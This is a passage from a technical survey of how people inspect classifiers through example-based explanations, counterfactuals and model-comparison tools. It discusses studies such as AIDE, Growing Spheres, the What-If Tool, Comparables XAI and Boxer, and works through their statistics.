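The gain of ten percentage points slightly overstates the effect, because the two groups judged different mixes of correct and wrong labels. About 53% of the labels were wrong for the first group and 50% for the second, which lowered the first group's score because it accepted nearly every label. If half the labels had been wrong for both groups, they would have scored 56.6% and 64.5%. That gain of about eight points is still large compared with the variation between participants.

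Part of this gain came from a stricter criterion. People who saw rival species rejected many more wrong labels, but they also rejected more than twice as many right ones. Under the simple signal detection model, their sensitivity ($d'$) was also higher, at about 0.82 compared with 0.58 for people who didn't see rivals. With an unbiased criterion, the two groups would have scored about 66% and 61%, respectively. So a little over half of the eight-point gain seems to reflect a better ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, and the rest comes from correcting the extreme leniency of people who didn't see rivals. This is more encouraging than the result for matched patches, which seemed to work mainly by making people stricter.

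Whether the display pays depends on how often the model is wrong. Let $q$ be the share of labels that are wrong. People shown rival species do better overall if

$$0.4931\,q + 0.7978\,(1-q) > 0.2228\,q + 0.9099\,(1-q).$$

They catch 27.03 percentage points more of the wrong labels and lose 11.21 points on the right ones, so the break-even share is

$$q = \frac{11.21}{11.21 + 27.03} \approx 29.3\%.$$

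The re-ranked bird model is wrong on only 11.41% of its test photographs. If people judged right and wrong labels as accurately on that mix as they did in the study, they would score 76.3% when shown examples from rival species and 83.2% when shown neighbours from the predicted species. Accepting every label would score 88.6%. Showing rival examples beats accepting every label only when the model is wrong about 29% of the time or more. The groups were small, so the true break-even error rate could easily be 20% or 40%, but it is probably well above 11%.

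However, a developer hunting for errors cares more about finding them than about overall accuracy. At the natural error rate, the model would mislabel about 114 of 1,000 photographs. People who saw only the predicted species would reject about 105 labels, 25 of them wrong, while people who also saw rival species would reject about 235, 56 of them wrong. About 24% of the rejected labels are real errors in both cases, so rival examples let the developer find more than twice as many errors without checking more rejected labels per error. Rival examples would also be worth using at this error rate if accepting a wrong label did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

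An inspector could also use the display only for doubtful labels. If the model's confidence is a fair estimate of how often it is right, labels with a confidence below 0.7 should be wrong more than 30% of the time, which is above the break-even share. But that share applies only if people accept and reject labels at the same rates as in the experiment. Photographs that the model is unsure about are probably harder for people too, so someone would have to test whether those rates hold.

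The display also helped with dog breeds, where neighbours from the predicted class had made people less accurate in an earlier experiment. Nguyen and colleagues report that people's overall accuracy rose from 63.55% to 69.21%, and that people became significantly better at spotting the model's errors. The break-even share for dogs can't be calculated from overall accuracy, because that figure doesn't separate out how many correct labels people rejected.

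Both experiments compare two ways of choosing neighbours, but neither experiment includes a group that saw no neighbours. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen included such a group in their bird study, and it scored 65.5% on an even mix, about the same as people who saw rival species here. The two studies used different participants and classifiers, and the re-ranked model's errors may be harder to spot because the comparator has already corrected some of the easy ones. Even so, rival examples may mostly undo the harm that one-sided neighbours cause, and it isn't clear that they are better than showing no neighbours.

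Asking for a yes/no answer may also have limited the benefit. People could compare five species, but they still needed a criterion for saying yes. Asking which of the five birds looked most like the new one would have avoided this, and a choice other than the predicted species would also have suggested the correct label. But inspectors would need a "none of these" option for errors where the true species isn't on the screen, which would partly bring back the need for a criterion.

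### When informative examples make a model look worse

Rival examples can also change people's opinion of the model, which is distinct from their accuracy. *The effects of example-based explanations in a machine learning interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a person draws a named object and a neural network tries to recognise it. The player knows the correct class from the start because the game names it.

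The researchers tried two kinds of explanation, both made from drawings in the training data. A normative explanation showed drawings of the object the player was supposed to draw. If the network had failed to recognise an avocado, the player saw avocados from the training data. A comparative explanation showed drawings of other objects that looked like the player's drawing, such as pears or potatoes.

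Cai and colleagues found that when the network failed to recognise a drawing, players who received normative explanations felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative explanations didn't always improve players' view of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that these explanations sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised people.

The two explanations give a player different information. Drawings of typical avocados suggest that hers was unusual, which makes the failure look reasonable and puts some of the blame on her. A row of potato drawings shows what the network confused her drawing with. If she drew a clear stone in her avocado, the potatoes suggest that the network gave the stone too little weight. She has then learned about a real weakness in the network and might reasonably rate it lower.

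Lower ratings therefore don't settle whether people learned anything from comparative explanations. People's sense that they understand a system may not match their ability to predict its outputs, and their rating of its capability is useful to an inspector only if it is accurate. To test what players learned, researchers would have to ask them which drawings the network will fail on next.

Showing similar training cases can also make a model's mistakes seem less wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports this effect in two experiments with 349 people. It also reports that people trusted the classifier less, and found it less reasonable, once its error rate rose above about 4%, so people do respond to errors they notice. A display that lowers people's ratings of the model after a mistake may therefore be better for an inspector.

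### Choosing examples by their effect on the model

Probable-class neighbours show which species a bird resembles, but they may not be the photographs that led the model to its label. If the model relies on the grey sea, an inspector would want to see the training photographs that led it to do so. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that looks for such photographs, including both those that support the label and those that oppose it.

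It starts with influence. Roughly, the influence of a training case on a prediction is how much worse the prediction would fit the model if developers had trained it without that case:

$$I(z, z_t) = \ell(z_t, \theta_{-z}) - \ell(z_t, \theta).$$

Here $z$ is the training case, and $z_t$ is the case under inspection with its predicted label. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters it would have had if trained without $z$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the label a low probability. A training case supports the prediction if removing it raises the loss, and opposes the prediction if removing it lowers the loss. With two classes, a training case that opposes one label supports the other, so the opposing cases are the model's evidence for the rival class.

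Retraining the model without each training case in turn would take far too long. AIDE uses a standard approximation, which up to a constant is

$$I(z, z_t) \approx g(z_t)^{\top} H^{-1} g(z),$$

where $g$ lists how the loss on a case changes with each of the model's numbers, and $H$ describes how the total training loss curves around the trained model. Researchers disagree about how well this works for deep networks, whose loss doesn't have the simple bowl shape that the formula assumes.

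Each influential training case then falls into one of four groups, depending on its influence and its label.

| | Training case has the predicted label | Training case has the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the prediction | Support: the case looks like these, and they have the same label | Support by contrast: the other class looks like this, and the case doesn't |
| Opposes the prediction | Oppose by contrast: the predicted class looks like this, and the case doesn't | Oppose: the case looks like these, and they belong to the other class |

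Influence alone tends to pick mislabelled or odd training cases, because these affect the decision boundary so much that they influence almost every prediction. AIDE therefore also favours cases that resemble the one under inspection and differ from each other. From the most influential cases in each group, it builds a small set $E$ that aims to maximise

$$\sum_{z \in E}\big(0.2\,|I(z,z_t)| + 0.8\,P(z,z_t)\big) + 0.5\,D(E),$$

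where $P$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $D$ is higher when the examples in the set are less alike. Nematov and colleagues chose the three weights by trial.

AIDE shows different groups of examples depending on why the person is inspecting a prediction. For a correct prediction, it shows the two supporting groups, so the person can see where the boundary between the classes lies. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows Support and Oppose, which present the best evidence for each label. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

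This is sensible for someone who already knows whether the prediction is right, but it could mislead someone who doesn't. An inspector who mistakes a wrong label for a correct one would see only training cases that support that label, and the display would still look balanced because half of the cases would come from the other class. AIDE is better suited to finding the cause of a known error than to spotting errors. An inspector who isn't sure whether the prediction is right could ask for all four groups every time.

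The method can help with debugging, as when a classifier that separates pictures of dogs and fish labelled a fish as a dog. The supporting dogs and the opposing fish all appeared with people, but the fish that supported the prediction by contrast did not. Nematov and colleagues concluded that the classifier treated people as a sign of a dog, probably because people appear more often with dogs than with fish in the training data. They then found other misclassified fish in pictures with people. That fits their explanation, but a stronger check would compare how often the classifier mislabels fish pictured with people and fish pictured without them.

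Another picture showed both a dog and a fish. It was labelled "fish", but the classifier chose "dog". The opposing examples included other pictures of both animals that were also labelled "fish", which suggested that whoever labelled the data had followed a rule for such pictures and that the classifier hadn't learned it properly. Ordinary neighbours from the predicted class could not have revealed this, since they would all have been labelled "dog".

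To test whether the method finds such rules reliably, Nematov and colleagues planted some in a collection of text messages labelled as spam or not spam. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as not spam. When AIDE was then given new French messages, 99% of the supporting examples it returned and 90% of the opposing ones were also French. Choosing by influence alone did about as well on this rule, with 93% and 91%. On a rule about short messages with a question mark, AIDE did clearly better among the supporting examples, with 88% compared with 52% for influence alone.

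These tests show that AIDE displays the relevant examples, but not that people notice what those examples have in common. The user study with 33 unpaid volunteers doesn't settle this either. About half described themselves as experts or advanced in machine learning. The volunteers looked at one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous prediction with AIDE's examples, and rated how much the examples helped. For the correct prediction, 31 agreed that the explanation had helped them understand it, compared with 26 for the wrong one and 24 for the ambiguous one. All 33 thought that the contrast between groups had improved their understanding.

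Nematov and colleagues didn't have volunteers try another method because, they say, the volunteers might have guessed which one the researchers preferred. The study also didn't measure whether anyone correctly identified the cause of an error or predicted another output. The volunteers were enthusiastic about contrast, but this is hard to interpret because people's ratings in the QuickDraw study depended partly on how good the examples made the system look. A more useful test would show participants several misclassified fish pictures, with either AIDE's four groups or an equal number of ordinary neighbours, and count how many participants work out that the people in the pictures caused the errors.

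## Comparing a case with altered versions of itself

A misclassified picture of a fish differs from its nearest neighbours in dozens of ways, so an inspector has to guess which difference mattered. The inspector can instead alter a copy of the picture, so that the two differ only where the copy was changed. If erasing a person from the picture changes the label from "dog" to "fish", the person's presence caused the error, at least in that picture.

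Someone still has to decide what to erase. The heartbeat tool's editor left that decision to the physicians, and the editor made little difference to their answers. Software can instead search for the smallest change that alters the model's output. A counterfactual is usually defined as this smallest change.

### The smallest change that alters the label

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, turn this definition into a formula. If $g(x)$ is the model's label for case $x$, the counterfactual $x^*$ is

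$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \{\, c(x,x') \;:\; g(x') \neq g(x) \,\}, \qquad c(x,x') = \lVert x-x'\rVert_2 + \gamma\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_0 .$$

The formula selects the case with the smallest sum of two terms from all possible cases that get a different label. The first term is the straight-line distance from the original case. The second is the number of features that differ, multiplied by $\gamma$. Without the second term, the answer might be a tiny adjustment to every feature at once, which nobody could read.

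The formula does not include the true label, so like most explanations, a counterfactual shows where the model's decision boundary is but not whether it is in the right place.

Laugel and colleagues find counterfactuals with an algorithm called Growing Spheres. It only needs to submit cases to the model and read the resulting labels, so it works without training data or access to the model's internals.

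1. The software generates random cases within a small radius of the original and asks the model to label them.
2. If any of them gets a different label, the software halves the radius and tries again, until every case inside has the original label. Otherwise it might overlook a closer part of the boundary.
3. It then generates cases in a thin shell just outside that radius, then in the next shell, and so on until a case gets a different label. It keeps the closest such case.
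4. It takes the feature that changed least and sets it back to its original value. If the label is still different, it does the same with the next smallest change. It stops when undoing a change would bring back the original label, and keeps that change.

Suppose a bank's model uses three features, each rescaled from 0 to 1: income (up to \$100,000), debt (up to \$50,000) and time in the current job (up to 20 years). Its score is three times income, minus twice debt, plus time in the job, and it approves anyone who scores at least 1. The search might go like this with a starting radius of 0.02 and a few dozen random cases per shell.

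| | Income | Debt | Time in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | \$40,000 | \$15,000 | 4 years | 0.80 | Refuse |
| Closest approved case, in the shell from 0.04 to 0.06 | \$45,000 | \$13,500 | 4.2 years | 1.02 | Approve |
| Time in job set back | \$45,000 | \$13,500 | 4 years | 1.01 | Approve |
| Debt set back too | \$45,000 | \$15,000 | 4 years | 0.95 | Refuse |

The software therefore keeps the change in debt and reports that the model would have approved the applicant if they had had \$5,000 more income and \$1,500 less debt.

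Raising income alone to \$46,700 would be a better answer by the formula. With $\gamma = 1$, its total is only 1.07, compared with about 2.06 for the two changes. The search misses this answer because it minimises distance first and drops features afterwards, without ever using $\gamma$. Laugel and colleagues present the method as an approximation, and it is fairly rough.

Laugel and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts from 58 features whether a news article will get more than 1,400 shares. The model labelled one article, about the White House looking for programmers, "not popular". The label would have changed if the least popular article it referred to had received 2,016 more shares and the article's own keywords had a stronger record. Across 11,893 test articles, no counterfactual changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer. Laugel and colleagues take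 this as a sign that the explanations are readable, but they didn't test this with people.

### Cases that could not exist

Growing Spheres generates its cases at random, so nothing keeps them realistic. Laugel and colleagues also applied it to a model that tells handwritten 8s from 9s. Many of the changed pixels made sense because they lay at the lower left, where an 8 has a closed loop and a 9 doesn't. Others lay in places such as the top right corner, for no obvious reason. The altered images weren't proper digits, and a person would probably still have read one of them as the original digit.

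Laugel and colleagues accept such results because they want to learn about the classifier, not about digits. An inspector could reasonably do the same, since a classifier whose output changes over a few stray pixels has a weakness worth knowing about. But those pixels may have little to do with its mistakes on ordinary handwriting. The problem is probably worse with photographs. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers have long known that very slight alterations can change a label, so the smallest change that relabels the tern photograph might be invisible. The inspector would then have two photographs with different labels and no visible difference between them.

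### The nearest real case with another label

One way to avoid impossible cases is to use only real ones. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a program from Google that does this. If person X was refused a loan, the program finds the most similar person who got one.

The program adds up the differences between two people, feature by feature:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{i} \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\sigma_i} + \sum_{j} p_j\,\mathbb{I}[x_j \neq x'_j].$$

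The first sum covers numeric features such as income, and $\sigma_i$ is the feature's standard deviation in the data. The second covers categorical features such as occupation, and $p_j$ is the chance that two random people have the same value. A mismatch therefore adds more to the distance when most people share the same value for that feature. Users can also choose straight-line distance instead.

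According to PAIR's online guide, *What-If Tool*, the program shows the selected case and its counterfactual side by side, with the differing values in green. With more than two classes, it picks the most similar case with any other label. By default, the distance ignores features that are unique to each case, such as images, so a developer with bird photographs would have to supply a different measure. If she used distance in the embedding, the "counterfactual" would be the nearest neighbour with another label.

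A real case is realistic, but it usually differs from the original in several features at once. Wexler and colleagues give an example from a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least \$50,000 a year. The network predicted that one person with a capital gain of \$3,411 earned less than that. The most similar person predicted to earn at least \$50,000 was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of \$0. An inspector might conclude that a smaller capital gain raises the prediction, which seems backwards, or that the longer hours made the difference.

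The program also lets users edit a case. When Wexler and colleagues raised the same person's capital gain to \$20,000, the score for the higher-income group rose from 0.336 to 0.991, so a larger gain also changed the label. A plot of the score across the range of capital gains showed that the network treated small gains as a sign of low income, but not zero gains or large ones. About 90% of people in the data had no capital gains, which probably explains why the network learned to treat zero separately.

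Someone who saw only one of these counterfactuals would have inferred a rule that fails for slightly different values. A counterfactual shows the classifier's output at one point near one case, and a feature's effect can reverse as its value changes further. Sweeping the feature through its range is an easy way to check for this, but like a counterfactual, it holds the person's other features fixed.

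Wexler and colleagues developed the program with four teams and eight individuals at their company, who used an early version in their work for two to three weeks. They later ran one workshop with five novices and another with more than 70 people. In one case study, a researcher found that changing a certain feature never changed the output in any case they tried. The cause was a previously unnoticed bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model. This was a real debugging success, but the workshops and case studies didn't measure whether people find more faults with counterfactuals than without them.

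### Counterfactuals for whole groups

One counterfactual may hold only near one case, but a developer can collect hundreds and look for what they share. *AdViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this. The tool divides the range of each numerical feature into bins. For each case, it moves one feature at a time to another bin or category, each time making the move that changes the model's prediction most, until the label changes. It stops without a result if changing the label would require changing too many features or moving one of them too far.

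The screen has a column for each feature, and curved arrows show the moves. Many arrows in one column mean that the feature often decides the label. Each column is split in two so that a developer can compare two groups of cases, such as correct and mistaken approvals.

Gomez and colleagues demonstrated the tool on applications for home credit, where the model predicts whether a borrower will pay on time. They compared borrowers the model correctly predicted would pay on time with borrowers it wrongly predicted would. The two groups looked almost identical, except on a risk estimate from an outside source. More than half of the first group scored between 80 and 82 on that estimate, but less than a fifth of the second did. This difference gives a developer something to investigate, although it doesn't explain why the model went wrong.

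The arrows showed that almost every counterfactual involved the average age of the borrower's credit accounts. Gomez and colleagues consider this a flaw in the model, because applicants can't quickly change how long they have had credit. Such advice would be useless to an applicant, but a change that nobody can make is as informative to an inspector as any other, because it shows what the model relies on.

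In another result, many rejected applicants would have needed a much higher number of recent credit inquiries to get a better prediction, higher even than the accepted applicants had. Gomez and colleagues say that either the model's criteria for a good borrower are distorted or their search allowed changes that were too large. The tool can't show which explanation is right, but checking how the model classifies real applicants with many inquiries might, if the data contain any.

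This demonstration is the only evaluation in the paper, and its authors carried it out themselves. They chose which groups to compare and already knew how to read the arrows, so it shows what an expert user can find with the tool. It is unclear whether other developers would find the same things.

### Several counterfactuals for one decision

The applicant in the loan example had other ways to get approved. About \$6,700 more income would have been enough, and so would \$5,000 less debt or four more years in the job. On the rescaled features these are changes of 0.067, 0.1 and 0.2, so the income change is the smallest. But if the developer had rescaled debt to run up to \$100,000, the same cut in debt would count as 0.05 and would be the smallest instead. The smallest change therefore depends on a scaling choice that the applicant never sees, which is a good reason to show more than one counterfactual.

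*Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (Bove, 2023) tested whether such comparisons help people who know little about AI or finance. The study used answers from 109 volunteers, who all read about a fictional graphic designer whose loan application a model had rated as too risky. Each volunteer saw one of three displays. The first showed a single counterfactual. The second showed a set of them, drawn from 23 that each changed at most two features. The third added aids for comparing them, such as feasibility ratings for each change and buttons that filtered the counterfactuals.

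| | One counterfactual | Several | Several, with comparison aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the shared example (of 7) | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Correct answers to all questions (of 14) | not compared | 9.78 | 9.66 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Seeing several counterfactuals improved understanding significantly, with or without the aids. The seven questions concerned an example that appeared in every display, so the extra examples seem to have helped people make sense of that one. The aids added nothing to understanding. Satisfaction was significantly higher with several examples and aids than with a single example, but the other differences in satisfaction could be chance. (Bove describes the satisfaction scale as running to 6 in one place and 5 in another. The scores are low on either.)

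The display that people liked best wasn't the one they understood best, though the two were close. The aids also seemed to help people recognize feasible examples, which the questions didn't measure. When asked which examples they would choose to explain the decision, ten people with the aids picked the most feasible ones, compared with four who saw several examples without them.

Their written answers also showed that fifteen people who saw several examples mistakenly thought the changes were meant to be made together. One of them advised the designer to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, combining changes from three separate examples. In the simple loan model, making all the changes would still lead to approval, but with needless effort. In a model like the income network, where the effect of a feature can reverse, changes that work separately may not work together. Putting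 "or" between the examples might prevent some of this confusion.

Bove's study also measured understanding narrowly. People agreed or disagreed with statements, for example that a loan ten months shorter would have changed the prediction, and they could look at the display while they answered. They didn't have to predict the model's decision on a new applicant or say whether a decision was wrong. The results show that people read several counterfactuals better than one, but reading them is only part of inspecting a model.

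### Adjusting one case until it matches another

A counterfactual starts from the case under inspection and alters it. Estate agents work in the opposite direction when they value a house. They start from similar houses that have sold, called comparables, and adjust each price for how that house differs from the one they are valuing. Suppose a comparable sold for \$500,000, and the house being valued is 500 square feet larger and three miles farther from the centre. At \$20,000 per thousand square feet and \$5,000 per mile, the agent adds \$10,000 for size, subtracts \$15,000 for distance, and arrives at \$495,000.

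*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to explain a model's estimates. It shows people a few real cases next to the new one, along with how much each difference should change the value. With ordinary neighbouring cases, people have to work out for themselves how much a bigger garden or an older roof changes a house's value.

The simple version fits a straight line to the model's behaviour around each comparable and extends it to the new house. This works badly if the comparable is very different and the model isn't linear. An extra bathroom may add a lot to a house with one and almost nothing to a house with five. The other version, which Zhang and colleagues call a trace, gets there in steps through a series of imaginary houses. On each step $\tau$, between one imaginary house $\chi_{\tau-1}$ and the next $\chi_\tau$, the estimate follows its own straight line,

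$$\tilde{y}(x) = w_\tau^{\top} x + b_\tau .$$

Here $w_\tau$ says how much each attribute is worth on that step, and $b_\tau$ makes each line begin where the last one ended. The first house in the series is the comparable and the last matches the new house. Software adjusts the imaginary houses and the lines together to keep five penalties small:

- **Faithfulness**: the gap between the trace and the model's own prediction, $|\hat{y}(x)-\tilde{y}(x)|$.
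- **Sparsity**: the total amount of change between successive houses, $\sum_\tau \lVert\chi_\tau-\chi_{\tau-1}\rVert_1$, which favours steps that alter few attributes.
- **Disjointness**: the number of steps on which the most frequently changed attribute changes. Ideally each attribute changes only once.
- **Monotonicity**: reversals of direction, either in an attribute or in the value.
- **Evenness**: how much the price changes vary in size from step to step.

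The last four make a trace easier to follow but less faithful to the model. For house prices, Zhang and colleagues gave sparsity and disjointness ten times the weight of the other three.

In their worked example, a comparable sold for \$600,000.

| Step | Change | Effect on price | Price after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −\$76,800 | \$523,200 |
| 2 | Condition from 3 to 4 | +\$2,800 | \$525,900 |
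| 3 | Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +\$44,800 | \$570,700 |

A second comparable comes out at \$662,300. The display weights the two by their similarity to the new house, 46% and 54%, and gives an estimate of \$620,200. The prices are rounded.

The third step looks odd, because hardly anyone would pay \$44,800 to live 0.05 miles closer to downtown. The model's predictions might jump suddenly there, which an inspector would want to know about, but the trace may also be wrong. The model's predictions for the two houses fall by \$49,800, from \$554,400 to \$504,600, while the three steps add up to a fall of only about \$29,200. An easy-to-follow trace can still misstate what the model does, so a display for inspectors should show this discrepancy.

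### How people did with the adjustments

Zhang and colleagues tested the displays on 330 online participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each participant used one of four displays: comparables alone, comparables with a single straight-line formula fitted to all of them, comparables with straight-line adjustments, or comparables with traces. The number of comparables varied from one to four. After four practice cases with feedback, participants gave a range they were 90% confident contained the true value. The researchers took the middle of each range as the participant's estimate.

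People who saw traces had significantly smaller errors than the other three groups (p < .0001), which didn't differ reliably from one another. The trace group also gave narrower ranges (p = .0008). Because a narrow range can miss the true value, a third measure treated each range as the middle 90% of a bell curve and took the height of the curve at the true value. The trace group did best on this too. None of the measures counted how often the ranges contained the true value, which would have shown more directly whether people were overconfident.

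Participants made smaller errors with two comparables than with one, but errors were larger again with four than with three, perhaps because there was too much to read. The whole survey took a median of 52 minutes, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the time spent on each display, so the traces may have taken extra time. Participants didn't rate any of the displays as significantly easier to use.

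It is less clear whether the steps themselves helped. Every display included an estimate calculated from the comparables, and in simulations on house prices the estimate from traces was the most accurate of the four. Participants may have done better just by copying it. In an earlier study with 25 students, one said they checked whether the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the price on the screen. Another stopped opening the steps after a few cases. Showing all participants the same estimate, but only half of them the steps behind it, would test whether the steps help.

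Five property professionals who tried the displays liked seeing one attribute change at a time, as in their own work. One objected that the imaginary houses have no market price, so each step builds on a figure that nobody can check. This is a milder form of the problem of impossible cases, because each trace begins with a real sale.

### From prices to class labels

All of this concerns estimated values, and participants never accepted or rejected a label. An error of \$20,000 has no direct equivalent when the only answers are "approve" and "refuse". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method could work for a classifier if the trace followed the model's probability for a class. For the refused loan applicant, the display might start from an approved applicant with an approval probability of 0.8 and change one feature at a time until the probability fell to the refused applicant's 0.35.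 The label would change at the step where the probability dropped below 0.5.

The trace would also have to start from the model's probability instead of a known outcome, because a past applicant either repaid or didn't, while a house's sale price can fall between the extremes. Adding adjustments to probabilities can also give impossible results, such as 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Developers could avoid this by adding on the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and converting back, but most people would find log-odds harder to read than dollars.

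The order of the steps would matter too. If a model approves people who have either a high income or low debt, and a trace removes both in turn, the one removed second appears to cause the refusal. An inspector could reverse the order to see whether the apparent cause changes.

The method also needs named attributes. Zhang and colleagues intend it for decisions that people make by weighing attributes one by one, and contrast these with images, where people see similarity at a glance. Tracing a path from one tern to another would first require turning the photographs into measurements such as bill length and cap colour. If the model relies on the grey sea but nobody measured the background, the trace would not show that reliance.

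## Tools that compare groups of cases and whole classifiers

A counterfactual explains one prediction. A developer needs to compare thousands of predictions if the bird model fails on photographs from cheap phones, or if she has to choose between two versions of it. That is too many to look at one by one, so most tools turn predictions into counts and let her choose which cases to count. She may still open some photographs, but she mostly compares bars and dots, and the screen layout determines how much she has to remember as she compares them.

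### Side by side, overlaid or subtracted

In 2011 the computer scientist Michael Gleicher and colleagues sorted visual comparisons into three basic designs. Suppose a developer wants to know how accurate two bird classifiers are on each of the 200 species.

In a side-by-side design (juxtaposition), each classifier has its own chart with 200 bars. Both charts are easy to read. But to compare them, she has to find a species in one, remember the height of its bar, and find the same species in the other, which is manageable for five species but not for 200.

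An overlaid design (superposition) puts both classifiers in one chart, for example with a blue dot and a red dot for each species. The user can see the gap between the dots and has almost nothing to remember. But the dots start to cover each other, and a few more classifiers would make the chart unreadable.

In an explicit encoding, software subtracts one accuracy from the other for each species and draws only the difference. A user can then sort the species by the size of the gap without remembering the accuracies. But a gap of ten points looks the same whether the accuracies are 95% and 85% or 50% and 40%. Someone also has to decide in advance that subtraction is the right comparison.

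Designers often mix these approaches. In *VMS*, He, Raj and colleagues (2024) present a tool for comparing models that predict how long a patient will stay in intensive care. They sketched versions that showed only the difference between the weights two models gave to each measurement, such as blood pressure. The finished tool instead draws two small bars side by side, so users see both weights and judge the difference by eye. The bars are so close together that users have to remember very little to compare them.

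### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Gleicher later led the project behind *Boxer*, which uses all three designs. Its basic unit is a box, meaning any bar or table cell on the screen together with the cases it counts. Clicking a box selects those cases. A user can have two selections at once, one cyan and one magenta, and the other boxes then show coloured stripes for how many of their cases belong to each. A control panel computes the overlap of the two selections, or the cases in one but not the other, and the user can make the result a new selection.

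Suppose classifiers A and B both label the same 1,000 bird photographs, 250 from phones and 750 from proper cameras. Each gets 880 right.

| | Phone photographs | Camera photographs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 165 | 625 | 790 |
| Only A wrong | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Only B wrong | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

A developer who wants to know what is wrong with A clicks on the bar for A's errors, which selects 120 photographs. The stripe on the phone bar shows that 80 of them came from phones, although phones took only a quarter of all the photographs. She selects the phone photographs too, clicks on the overlap to get those 80, and sees that B labels 70 of them correctly.

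These 70 are useful for debugging, because B's success suggests that the photographs contain enough information to identify the bird. But they exaggerate B's advantage, because she chose photographs that A got wrong. A scores zero on them, so any classifier that makes different errors will look better. If B were as good as A on phone photographs and their errors were unrelated, B would still get about 68% of these 80 right. Over the whole collection, each classifier makes 120 errors, and the other is right on 90 of them.

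To compare the classifiers fairly, she has to use all 250 phone photographs. A is right on 68% of them and B on 94%. On camera photographs, A is right 95% of the time and B 86%, so the better classifier depends on whether the photographs will come from phones or cameras.

*Boxer* describes a similar task with a classifier for poisonous mushrooms. The developers wanted a version that didn't need each mushroom's recorded colour, so they used a second program to predict the colour from the other features. To check whether wrong colour predictions were causing new errors, they selected the mushrooms that the original classifier got right and intersected them with those that the new version got wrong. Most of these were white, and the second program hadn't predicted white for any of them.

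In another example, a classifier sorts 554 plays from the fifteenth to the seventeenth century into genres. Small changes to one linguistic feature left its accuracy about the same but changed which plays it classified correctly. It now got 20% of its original errors right, but new errors offset these gains. The stable accuracy alone would normally suggest that the feature hardly matters.

Being able to select any group also makes false discoveries easy. If a developer tries 50 unrelated groups and notes any gap that chance alone would produce one time in 20, she has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. She should check any group she finds this way on new photographs before changing the classifier.

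### When the classifier gives a score

The original Boxer handled only plain labels. *Trinary Tools for Continuously Valued Binary Classifiers* (Gleicher, Yu and Chen, 2022) extends it to classifiers that answer a yes/no question with a score, such as a number from 0 to 1 for heart disease.

Before using the scores, a developer has to check whether they mean anything. A classifier is calibrated if the scores match how often the answer turns out to be yes:

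$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{score} = s) = s.$$

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.8 have the disease. The tool plots the actual share of patients with the disease against the score, so a well-calibrated classifier gives a roughly diagonal line. It can draw one line for each classifier or each group of patients.

The developer then sets thresholds, which work like a person's criterion. A single threshold divides the scores into yes and no, and adding a second creates a middle band where the classifier gives neither answer, which Gleicher and colleagues call "unsure". This band is useful in medicine, where a doctor can order another test.

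If the scores are calibrated and she can assign a penalty to each outcome, she can calculate the thresholds directly. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed disease, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for another test. For a patient with probability $p$ of disease, the average penalty is $10p$ for answering no and $2(1-p)$ for answering yes. Answering no therefore has a lower average penalty than testing only if $p < 0.1$, and answering yes only if $p > 0.5$, so patients between 0.1 and 0.5 should have the test. In practice people find such penalties hard to state, so the tool lets her move the thresholds and see how the errors and the share of unsure answers change. She can also choose thresholds on one sample and check them on another.

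Gleicher and colleagues demonstrate this on three heart-disease classifiers, each about 87% accurate. One, a random forest, missed more sick patients than the other two. Another, a nearest-neighbour classifier, gave extremely low scores to many of the sick patients it missed, so treating middle scores as unsure would not have caught them. The researchers chose the third, a logistic regression, and set the thresholds so that about 20% of patients got no answer.

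Its errors were spread evenly between men and women, but men were far more likely to get an unsure result. A developer who examined only the errors would have missed this difference. More generally, when a classifier can return an unsure result, a group can have few errors simply because the classifier rarely gives that group a definite result.

### One dot for each case

Counts don't show which individual cases two models disagree about. Manifold, a tool that He and colleagues describe, adds a scatterplot for this. Each dot is a case, and its two coordinates are the probabilities that two models give to the same class. If both models give a high probability that a photograph shows a Caspian Tern, its dot lies at the top right. If only one does, the dot lies at the top left or bottom right. A developer can see every disagreement at once without matching photographs across two charts, and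 can select a cluster of dots to study its features.

The scatterplot shows only two models at a time, so comparing every pair takes 10 plots for five models and 45 for ten. He and colleagues use the same kind of plot. They considered showing all the models together, with one vertical axis per model and a line for each patient, but the two machine learning experts who stood in for users during the design found this too complicated.

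DeepCompare compares deep learning models case by case and, according to *Boxer*, also connects their decisions to the structure of the networks. That could help a developer understand why two networks disagree about a tern, which she couldn't learn from their outputs alone. Relying on network structure also limits DeepCompare to deep learning models, while Boxer can compare a neural network with a decision tree or a set of handwritten rules.

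### Pulling cases towards chosen examples

Boxer can select A's errors only because someone has already labelled every photograph. Developers often need to find errors in a large unlabelled collection without reading all of it. AnchorViz, from Microsoft Research, is designed to make such errors stand out.

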